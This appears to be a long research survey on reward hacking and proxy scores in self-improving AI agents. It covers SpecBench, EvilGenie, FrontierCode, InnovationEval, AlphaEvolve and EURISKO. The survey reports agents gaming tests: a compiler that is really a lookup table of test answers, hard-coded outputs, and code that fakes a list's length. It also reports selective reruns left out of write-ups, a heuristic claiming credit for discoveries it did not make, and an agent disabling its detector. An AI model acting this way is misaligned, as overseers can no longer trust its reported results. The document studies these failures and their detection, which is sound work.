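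Zhao and colleagues suggest that the number of ways in which parts can interact grows much faster than the number of tests. In SpecBench, the average number of visible tests hardly grows at all:

| Size of reference program | Average lines | Average visible tests | Lines per visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 5,100 | 53 | 96 |
| 10,000–25,000 lines | 13,800 | 66 | 209 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 45,600 | 54 | 844 |

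The largest programs therefore have almost nine times as much code per visible test as the smallest. Developers who add tests as their program grows might see a slower rise. The programming language may matter too, since most of the small tasks are in Python and all the largest are in C or Go. The trend is probably real, but 27 points per tenfold increase is not a reliable estimate for other projects.

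### Keeping the best version so far

In these experiments, a coding agent wrote the program and an outer loop selected which version to work on next. Zhao and colleagues compared three loops. The simplest, linear refinement, always continues from the latest version and returns the last one. AIDE is a tree search that can branch from several versions and continues from the most promising.

The third loop is based on *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), which lets an AI agent run machine-learning experiments. The agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for exactly five minutes and checks one score, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of some validation text. If the score has fallen, the agent keeps the edit, and otherwise it discards it. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. The agent can change the model's architecture,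 size or training method, but it may not touch the file that contains the evaluation. A person writes the agent's instructions. *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* (Garry's List) describes a run in which the agent kept 15 of 83 edits.

This is plain hill climbing, so if two changes to an architecture improve the score only when combined, the search will reject the first one. The five-minute limit makes experiments comparable, but it also makes the score only a proxy for anyone who cares about longer training, since the model that learns fastest in five minutes may not be the best after a day.

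None of the three loops removed the gap in SpecBench. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a gap of between 43 and 48 points with every loop. OpenAI's Codex did best on the hidden tests with AIDE and had its largest gap with autoresearch. OpenCode, an open-source agent that ran several other models, had its largest gap with AIDE. It would be hard to recommend any of the three loops as a safeguard on this evidence.

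### What a longer search did

The gap did not shrink as the search continued, which suggests that agents did not simply need more time to turn a rough draft into a coherent program. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout. It rose late in the search under AIDE and linear refinement, and stayed flatter under autoresearch. The gap at the 90th percentile often grew.

However, a program can improve even as the gap widens. Suppose a program passes 40% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones, and further work raises these to 95% and 60%. The program is much better, though the gap has grown from 5 points to 35. Zhao and colleagues report the gap at each step, but the gap alone can't distinguish this case from a real decline in quality. In Gao and colleagues' reward-model experiments, by contrast, the gold score itself fell.

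One run of the C compiler task did end with a worse program than it had produced earlier. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a machine can run. Early in the run, Codex wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler on the same machine, and stored the expected outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. The new version identified which test program it had received and produced code that printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the hidden ones. AIDE chose it over the genuine compiler because its visible score was higher.

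The lookup table is also a local optimum. Replacing it with a real compiler would drop the visible score back to about 53%, so a loop that keeps only improvements could never do it. Adding the few missing entries to the table would raise the score immediately. The misleading score causes this stall, and a broader search for higher visible scores would not help, because the table already beats almost everything else. AIDE still had the real compiler in its search tree, but it could have returned to it only if something other than the visible score had guided the choice.

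### Proxy gains without real gains

Zhao and colleagues' paper includes an earlier version of the study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, in which agents tried to make code faster or better, not just correct. One part used 43 tasks from KernelBench. A kernel here is a small program that performs one operation on a graphics chip. The proxy metric was the kernel's speed when run alone, and the real measure was the training speed of a whole model that used the kernel. The other part used 10 optimisation problems from ALE-Bench, such as scheduling and packing. Agents saw their scores on some of the test cases, and the real measure covered the full hidden set.

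The study counted a result as reward hacking if the proxy improved but the real measure did not. This happened in 73.8% of optimisations on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench. On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a proxy gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100.

Some of these cases were exploits or close to it. An agent might switch off the calculation of gradients, which training needs, or tune the kernel to the one input size in the test. But the definition also covers legitimate work on something unimportant. If an operation takes up 2% of training time, doubling its speed shortens training by only 1%, which ordinary variation between runs could easily hide. The 73.8% is therefore a good estimate of how often a proxy gain was worthless in practice, but not of how often agents cheated. The frequency of worthless gains matters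 more for a self-improvement loop, because the loop would have kept all of those changes.

The study also tried a remedy called retrospection. At certain points, the model reviewed the history of the search, including code changes and scores, and judged whether the search was exploiting the benchmark. If it thought so, the next prompts included a warning. These were the rates of reward hacking:

| When the model reviewed the search | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
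|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best proxy score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

There is no obvious reason why reviewing 15% of steps should help when 10% and 20% do not. Reviewing after each new best score makes more sense, since that is when an exploit would appear. It had the best result on KernelBench but the worst on ALE-Bench, although the ALE-Bench figure is noisy because it comes from only 10 problems. Retrospection did not alter the selection rule, so a change that the model had correctly identified as an exploit could still be selected for its score.

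### Gaming or incompetence

The usual definition of reward hacking doesn't require intent, so every gap can be called reward hacking, but the remedy depends on the cause. Someone who suspects cheating will look for exploits and punish them, but that won't help an agent that tried to build a coherent database and failed.

Zhao and colleagues inspected the generated programs and found few deliberate exploits like the lookup table. Many more programs had features that worked separately but not together, or missed unusual cases. The researchers describe the SQL program as a natural result of optimising for one feature at a time, without any deliberate hacking.

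Zhao and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of incentive. They added tests of combinations to the visible set and left the hidden set unchanged. On the SQL task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agents could evidently build a coherent database but had no reason to until the visible tests rewarded it. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, which they attribute to conflicting demands on tightly connected code. On several other tasks, the gap barely changed, which suggests that the combinations were too hard for the agents.

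The compiler result suggests that better tests may not solve the problem. If a small fix for one test breaks another, the search may stall at a design that only a thorough rewrite could improve. A more faithful proxy would then make a local optimum more likely, although the experiment did not check whether this happened.

The models may also have had too little time. Each step had a limit of 10 minutes, or 20 for compilers, and a search typically lasted two to four hours. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, models also rebuild entire programs, without the original source code, and are graded on end-to-end tests, some of them hidden. According to Clark (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 solved one of its tasks in 14 hours for $251, while people would need an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% on the benchmark. The Decoder's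 *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode* reports that Opus 4.7 scored 56% and that every model failed the most complex programs. So models can write large programs that work as a whole when they have enough time and tests that run the whole program. Incompetence is therefore a temporary explanation for many of SpecBench's gaps, though perhaps not for those in the largest programs.

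A gap between visible and hidden test scores can also arise without features failing in combination. Zhao and colleagues tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. Its developers had relied on a standard suite of more than 900 C programs, and the compiler handled all of them correctly. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all of the 14.5-point gap came from programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three arguments to a function with two parameters. The compiler accepted these programs because the developers' suite contained only valid ones.

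Of the 299 hidden tests in this task, 61 check that the compiler rejects an invalid program. A compiler that handled every valid program correctly but never rejected an invalid one would pass the other 238 tests, or 80%, and could have a gap of 20 points even though all its features worked together. The C language requires these error checks, so omitting them is a fault, but a different one from the fault in the SQL database.

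Hidden tests can also be too strict, as some in SWE-bench Verified are. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write such tests to check one particular change. SpecBench's reference programs prove that it is possible to pass all its tests, but not that every correct program would pass them.

### Language models as detectors of cheating

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) took a much less favourable view of hidden tests in *EvilGenie*. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems and made cheating easy by putting the visible tests, their answers and the script that ran them in a folder the agent could edit. They held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and compared three ways to detect cheating: running these hidden tests, checking whether the agent had edited the test files, and asking a language model to judge the final code.

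Outright cheating was uncommon on the 145 problems with clear instructions and valid tests. Codex, running GPT-5, wrote the expected answers into its code on 0.7% of them, and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so on 2.1%. On nine problems whose tests rejected some correct answers, the rates were 44% for Codex and 33% for Claude Code. Cheating was sometimes the only way to pass those tests, so these rates reflect the faulty tests more than the agents. Claude Code also wrote heuristic solutions to 20.7% of the clear problems, using shortcuts that work for many inputs, such as always answering 0 for large numbers because 0 is usually right.

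The hidden tests did not reliably identify cheating. Across the three agents, which also included Google's Gemini CLI, nine solutions to the clear problems passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Of these, only two were cheating, three were heuristics, and four were legitimate attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Another three heuristic solutions passed every hidden test.

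The language-model judges did much better. On the clear problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors. This comparison included only 12 known cases of cheating among 308 solutions, including those on the nine faulty problems, and nobody manually reviewed every solution that the detectors passed. The judges may therefore have missed more cases than these figures suggest.

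These results don't contradict SpecBench, because the two used different kinds of hidden tests. Gabor and colleagues drew theirs at random from the same pool as the visible tests, so an agent that had solved the visible ones with a shortcut could often pass the hidden ones too. SpecBench's hidden tests combine features that the visible tests check separately. Hidden tests help mainly when they check something the visible tests don't.

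The judges in EvilGenie also had an easier task. A contest solution is usually short enough to read at once, and the usual signs of cheating, such as a list of answers or a command that opens the test file, are easy to recognise. Gabor and colleagues expect detection to be harder in large codebases, and mention another study in which judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench than on contest problems. Zhao and colleagues cite a collection of 517 agent runs in which GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the hacks. A judge looking for cheating would probably not flag the SQL database, because every piece of code in it is a genuine attempt at its own command. The judge would have to be told to check whether the pieces share what they need to.

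### Code that is fit to merge

Software maintainers review each proposed change, consider how it fits the rest of the program, and decide whether to merge it into the main code. METR applied this stricter standard to AI patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified and found, as mentioned earlier, that maintainers would reject roughly half of them. The changes were small, and the human versions averaged about 17 lines. The four maintainers did not know which patches came from people, and they didn't count missing tests against a patch, which favored the AI. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or didn't follow the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem.

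The same maintainers also rejected about a third of the human patches, all of which the projects had merged. METR therefore divided the AI merge rates by the human rate of 68%. The adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark's pass rates. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The agents had one attempt each, while a human developer would normally revise a patch after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

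A benchmark can automate part of such a review. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped to write 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. The benchmark checks that the new code works, breaks nothing else and changes only what it needs to. It also runs the agent's own tests on the old, faulty code, where they should fail, and a language model reviews the quality of the new code. Some criteria are blockers, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a later version also gives zero to runs that looked up the solution online.

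In one task, the agent has to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and sent the other lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so an ordinary test would pass. But if somebody later changed the function to write to a file, the file would contain only the first line of the warning. The maintainers treated this small failure of coherence as a blocker, though others might have merged the patch and fixed the lines themselves.

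In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 50 hardest tasks, 13.4%. Claude Fable 5 soon raised it to about 30%, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, it requires an agent to fix a bug everywhere it occurs when the instructions mention only one place. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on version 1.1. The eight models that Cognition compares scored between 44% and 55% on the older version, but between 18% and 46% on the new one. As with SpecBench's hidden tests, the models differ much more when the grading covers work that the instructions only imply.

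These scores are still proxies, and an agent could learn to satisfy the criteria without writing better code. To make this harder, each FrontierCode author tries to pass with a deliberately bad solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. The author also writes a different but valid solution to check that the criteria accept it. Cognition keeps the tasks private. A self-improvement loop that selected on these scores would test the criteria much more severely than their authors can, especially the criteria that a language model grades.

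## What benchmark scores miss about research judgement

Coding benchmarks use tasks that somebody has already judged worth doing, so they test little of the judgement that research requires. Several groups have therefore given AI agents research work without a ready-made plan and had people examine the results.

### An attempt to rediscover a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test that the research group Epoch AI built around one recent paper. That paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch tested two models that had never seen the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each had to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one, implement it, run the experiments and write up the results. Each had 3,000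 hours of computing on an AI chip and no internet access.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training, and when Epoch compared scores at similar training times and counted only what the method contributed, the figure fell to 15%. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement, achieving 2% of SDPO's gain according to Owen's full report (2026).

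When the agents struggled to make progress, both began to repeat nearly identical training runs and use the best results. This raises the score even if the method does nothing, as in the worked example of selection on a noisy score. The transcripts show that both agents recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them. Both agents also described their mechanisms in detail, even though the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

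Owen and Bye think the reruns were probably reward hacking, but they can't tell whether the cause was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Whatever the cause, it was poor research practice, because the agents repeated the experiments and then discarded the information this gave them. A researcher who suspects that a gain is luck repeats the experiment to find out, and reports all the runs.

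The 15% figure is harder to interpret. SDPO is a published success, and most human ideas for new training methods fail too, so an ordinary researcher with the same budget might also have fallen well short of it. The sample is also small, with only one paper and two models.

The low scores reflect difficulty carrying out ideas as well as a lack of good ones. Epoch also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, without mentioning it, but still did not match the original. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments, although the method works. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. The two skills are hard to separate, since someone who gets a bad result from a good method has to judge whether the fault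 lies in the method or in their code.

### Equal benchmark scores, unequal work

Epoch's other test uses tasks from its own employees' work. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 of these tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff, with 100% meaning that it could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

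One of Astra's mistakes shows how research judgement can fail. In a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities, whereas an experienced researcher would have suspected the setup first. The code ran and the experiment produced a result, so Astra might well have got full marks on a test of whether it could run an experiment.

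A second round in November included newer versions of both models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard. The two newest models roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, but they were 17 points apart on the hand-graded work:

| Model | Round | Benchmark index | Hand-graded work |
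|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | about 174 | 65% |

Between the rounds, OpenAI's model gained about five points on the index and none on the hand-graded work, while Anthropic's gained eight on the index and 17 on the hand-graded work. The comparison between rounds is rough, because the tasks or the grading may have changed, and there are so few tasks that one or two can noticeably move an average. But a loop that selected on the index would have had no basis for choosing between the two November models.

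Some of the 17 points may reflect skills other than judgement, such as graphic design, which the tasks also require. Hong lists more specific faults in the research tasks. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better human work. An agent that settles for its first attempt stops without searching for a better one. Asking it for ten attempts would help only if it could recognise the best one.

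No model met the standard on any task, but Epoch removes tasks that models can do, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. In November, two Claude models also matched an outside contractor at analysing a data centre. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones.

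Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two projects are too few to establish a failure rate. People who have spent months on a question may also favour their own approach, though these reviewers were unusually well placed to recognise a weak answer. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), which also draws on two case studies, objects that most evaluations of AI research agents use narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. Using such evaluations to judge progress towards self-improvement means extrapolating from a proxy metric.

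### How mathematicians revised their objectives

People can also supply the judgement while a machine does the searching. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 11 mathematicians spent three months using AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs. They ran more than 2,300 experiments on their own research problems and published several papers on the results.

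To start an AlphaEvolve experiment, the user provides a problem description, a simple initial program and an evaluation function that scores every candidate. AlphaEvolve can't edit this function, but its candidates can still exploit it. One program "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". In Python, the language AlphaEvolve's programs use, code can define its own kind of list and set the length it reports. An evaluation function that uses this length to count the points in a construction might then receive any number the program sets.

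AlphaEvolve's developers knew many such tricks and had built an AI critic to check experiments for loopholes before they start. The critic caught common ones, but new reward hacks still appeared regularly during the search. One mathematician said that often, when an experiment seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating". Bäuerle and colleagues don't report how often this happened. They work for the company that makes AlphaEvolve, though they are frank about its faults.

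The mathematicians' remedy was to run a short experiment, look at the results, change the evaluation function and start again. They started runs of several days only once the objective seemed right. They rarely read the programs, which could be over a thousand lines long, and instead looked at pictures of the constructions and the shape of the score curve. A series of tiny gains on the curve, for example, might be only chance or rounding error.

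Some revisions closed loopholes, but others helped a stalled search. One mathematician wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts, like planes in three dimensions) as possible. AlphaEvolve easily found a solution of the known size, then tried one idea after another with no sign of whether it was getting closer to a smaller one. The developers and the mathematician discussed giving partial credit for cutting most of the edges, but the mathematician warned that in this problem "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". They settled on a large penalty for each edge a candidate missed.

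A made-up scoring rule shows what is at stake. Suppose that each hyperplane costs 1 point, each missed edge costs *p* points, and a lower total is better. The search has a complete solution with six hyperplanes, which costs 6. It then finds a set of five that misses four edges:

| Penalty *p* | Six hyperplanes, none missed | Five hyperplanes, four missed | Five hyperplanes, three missed |
|---|---|---|---|
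| 0.1 | 6 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 13 | 11 |

With the small penalty, the incomplete set scores better than the real solution, so the search can get the best score without ever finding a complete set. The large penalty prevents this and still rewards reducing the missed edges from four to three. But every incomplete set now scores far worse than the solution the search already has, so a strict hill climber would stay with six hyperplanes. The large penalty works only if the search keeps some worse candidates, as an archive does. Here, fixing a misleading score makes a local optimum harder to leave, but a different selection rule can compensate.

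Bäuerle and colleagues call this intentmaking, because the mathematicians discovered what they wanted partly by seeing the results of what they had asked for. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a similar remedy, in which a person keeps revising the proxy, but their person knows the true objective from the start. Intentmaking depends on people recognising bad results. A mathematician can often see from a picture that a construction is nonsense, but researchers found the flaws in InnovationEval's write-ups only when they checked the underlying runs.

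### Can isolated self-improvement do more than raise test scores?

If people have to keep correcting the objective, an AI system that improves itself in isolation should eventually go wrong. Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that such a system would appear to approach superintelligence while only getting better at its own tests.

Reed starts from the claim that AI models become good at what they practise, with limited carry-over to other work. Language models could outscore law graduates on the bar exam, for example, long before they could practise law. Most of the practice material for other work doesn't exist. The internet contains plenty of writing about running a company, for instance, but few records of people doing it. Reed compares training on such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Coding is the main exception, because the internet contains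 the code that programmers write.

An isolated system could try to generate its own practice material, but Reed objects that it could not tell whether its simulated tasks matched the real ones. He cites METR's finding about patches that pass SWE-bench's tests but that maintainers would not merge. He also makes a more speculative argument, which he traces to the economist Friedrich Hayek, that customers and voters form their preferences only when they face a real choice. Until then, there is no preference data for an AI lab to buy or a simulator to copy. A system that learned extremely quickly after deployment would avoid this problem, but Reed doubts that anyone could develop such a learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

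The argument is strongest for work whose success depends on other people's reactions. It is weaker where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics, or where the simulation is the task itself, as in a video game. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. Models can practise a game like this without limit inside a data centre. Reed concedes that his claim about missing data is partly a guess, and that training on specific tasks may carry over to others better than he thinks.

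Real-world feedback is also less reliable than Reed suggests. He writes that the only evaluation that matters in the end is "the voter, the customer, the economy, and the bottom line". But the thumbs-up ratings that contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy came from real customers. Deployment provides information that laboratory tests don't, but someone still has to decide how far to trust it.

A lack of outside data also cannot explain what happened in InnovationEval. Training runs are what AI research studies, and the agents had thousands of hours of them. The agents received accurate feedback and searched it for lucky results. Reed's argument therefore leaves out a problem that would remain even in a laboratory with perfect access to the world.

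In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) agrees that AI models are becoming central to the development of their successors, but he expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. An intelligence explosion would require models to keep producing better models, each improvement to make the next one larger, and the process not to lose efficiency. Lambert expects efficiency losses to grow, with more repetition as a developer adds agents and computing power.

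His main reason is that the kind of research that agents can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at lowering a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, as in Karpathy's autoresearch, but a model with a lower error isn't always more useful to people. The best human researchers, he writes, make many ideas work together. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities.

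### Speed and judgement

Neither argument fits easily with the recent pace of AI development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's November report on how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI doing research work probably caused most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent more.

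OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October 2026 its agents completed an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. In September, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

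A doubled pace counts against Lambert's straight line, although the lower end of METR's range would be a modest change, and one acceleration doesn't establish an exponential curve. The faster pace is much weaker evidence about judgement. People at both companies still choose many of the projects, and a researcher who hands a task to an agent has already judged it worth doing. Agents could therefore finish twice as many tasks without getting better at choosing them.

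METR's estimate also relies on progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same index on which two models tied despite a 17-point difference in their work. The estimate is good evidence that benchmark performance is rising faster, but weaker evidence that models are becoming better researchers at the same rate. In a later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's researchers note that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. However, the gap between scores and judgement may close. Anthropic's model went from 65% to 82% on Epoch's hand-graded work in a single release, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year ago.

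Speed can also make up for poor judgement, up to a point. Suppose that 20% of a good researcher's ideas are real improvements, compared with 2% of an agent's, but that the agent can test ten times as many. Suppose also that each experiment approves 80% of the good ideas and, by chance, 5% of the bad ones:

| | Ideas tested | Good ideas among them | Good ideas approved | Bad ideas approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
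| Researcher | 100 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Agent | 1,000 | 20 | 16 | 49 |
| Agent, second test of approved ideas | 65 | 16 | 13 | 2 |

The agent finds as many improvements as the researcher, but three-quarters of what it reports is false. A second test takes only 65 more experiments and removes almost all the false results, so experiments that need few resources can replace much of the judgement about what to try.

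Benchmark scores can't replace the judgement to doubt a result. If the agent may rerun each of the 65 ideas up to ten times and report the best run, a bad idea has a 40% chance of passing. About 20 bad ideas then pass instead of 2, outnumbering the 16 good ones. To prevent this, someone other than the agent has to set the number of runs in advance and count them all.

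## Agents that grade their own progress

One of the first self-improving programs had a component that gained credit for work it hadn't done. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO at Stanford University around 1980 to discover useful concepts in fields such as mathematics, chip design and war games. It followed heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as trying to generalise an operation that has often succeeded. EURISKO stored its heuristics in the same format as its other concepts, so a heuristic could edit other heuristics or create new ones.

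Lenat (1983) describes EURISKO, a program that gave every concept a worth of up to 1,000, depending on how useful it had been. A new heuristic called H59 quickly reached 999, and at first nobody could see why. It had been adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a highly valued conjecture.

This kind of trick was hard to prevent because the heuristics could change all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard. Lenat eventually added a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify. This protects the scoring rule but not the information the rule relies on, which is how an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine could disable its detector. Another heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. That heuristic happened to be one of the first EURISKO deleted, which solved the problem.

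### Why AM ran out of discoveries

Lenat had made heuristics editable because EURISKO's predecessor, AM, had stalled. AM explored elementary mathematics. It defined each concept by a short LISP program that tested whether something was an example of it. AM looked for new concepts by changing parts of these programs. For example, it could turn the test for a set of sets into a test for a list of lists by replacing "set" with "list".

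This worked well because common mathematical concepts have very short definitions in LISP, so a small change often produced another useful concept. But AM built new concepts out of old ones, so their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. The same small changes then rarely produced anything useful. AM needed new heuristics to guide its search. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown describe its inability to find them as its ultimate limitation.

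Lenat's first attempts to let heuristics modify each other gave terrible results, because some heuristics were over a page of code long. He gradually split them into many small parts with specific purposes, which reduced the average part from 60 lines to 3. Small changes then began to produce valuable heuristics again. The remedy for AM's stall therefore worked, but it also made H59 possible.

EURISKO relied on more than its own ratings. It designed fleets for a war game called Traveller and tested them in simulated battles. After about every 12 hours of computing, Lenat removed the heuristics that seemed invalid and rewarded the good ones. The fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982, and Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit and EURISKO about 40%.

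Many of the winning ideas exploited loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. This was a success because the goal was to win the tournament, but it would have been reward hacking if the goal had been to design warships.

### Errors that an agent shares with its tests

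Language-model agents that maintain a growing program often write their own tests, since nobody can rewrite a full specification after every edit. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this practice in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*. In each of ten rounds, a language model edited both a program that played an Atari video game and the tests for that program. The tests gave a self-score between 0 and 1. The researchers also measured how well the program played under conditions hidden from the model, in which the game might, for example, repeat an earlier action. They call the difference between the two results the verifier-deployment gap.

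Seven models each worked on five games. All 35 final self-scores were at least 0.70, but 15 of the 35 programs played worse than random moves. In Pong, six of the seven programs got the lowest possible score. Some models never found a good strategy, and others found one but later edited it out, while their tests changed to suit the new version. The stronger models damaged their programs less, but their tests still didn't accurately reflect the hidden conditions.

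An agent's own tests can approve a faulty program even when the agent isn't cheating. Suppose a model wrongly assumes that the paddle in the game Breakout always responds at once. If both the program and its tests rely on this assumption, the program passes. The next edit then starts from a program that contains the mistake, and the model has a passing test as evidence that the assumption is correct.

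Guo and colleagues give a limit on how well any rule for accepting changes can do if it uses only the evidence the agent sees. If *α* is the chance of rejecting a change that does no harm and *β* the chance of accepting a harmful one, then

*α* + *β* ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how differently the two kinds of change look to the agent. It is the largest difference in probability that any observable event has between the two cases.

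Suppose harmless changes pass the agent's tests 95% of the time, harmful ones pass 85% of the time, and the agent sees only whether a change passes. The total variation distance (TV) between the results for harmless and harmful changes is then 0.10, so the rates of rejecting harmless changes and accepting harmful ones must add up to at least 90%. A loop that accepts every passing change reaches this minimum, since it rejects 5% of harmless changes and accepts 85% of harmful ones. If half of all proposals are harmful, so are 47% of the changes it accepts. Analyzing the same test results more carefully cannot lower the 90% minimum, but better tests could.

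*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) reports a similar problem in a task with no obvious right answer. A coding agent edited a website to increase sign-ups. A simulator on a separate network calculated the sign-ups from four features: a clear button to click, page size, the number of steps and text length. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles of the experiment, but there was none in 56% of them.

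In one run, the agent's first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 by removing unnecessary steps and adding a clear headline and button. It then added recommendations from other users, an email field and a named testimonial. All three are standard advice for sign-up pages, but sign-ups fell to 91. The agent's sense of what should work was a good guide only while there were large, obvious improvements to make.

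Park and Choi began this work after a loop of agents had run a consumer web service for about six weeks. The loop accepted a cycle if it produced a new way of analysing the situation. It accepted all 57 cycles that it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. The loop continued even after its agents recognised the stagnation, because an analysis of the stagnation also counted as progress. It had both problems, a stalled search and a misleading score that hid the stall. When an outside check on real results replaced the old rule, the agents started releasing changes instead of analysing. This is a single case without a control group, so something else might explain the change.

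### A stronger judge or a different signal

An obvious remedy is to have another, better model do the grading. In the website experiment, Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change. The agent could decide for itself, a stronger model could read the files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, or the simulator could accept only changes that increased sign-ups. Each method had three runs of six cycles, and the websites started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups:

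| Who decides | Changes accepted per run | Accepted changes that brought no gain | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 6.0 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 3.0 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 2.7 | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The zero in the last row follows from the rule, so it is not a finding. The stronger model helped little, which is the more interesting result. Its instructions were to reject changes by default, and they included a warning that decorative additions can make a page worse. It still accepted 40% of the harmful changes and rejected 37.5% of the good ones. Its input showed that a page had grown longer, but not how much harm the extra length would do.

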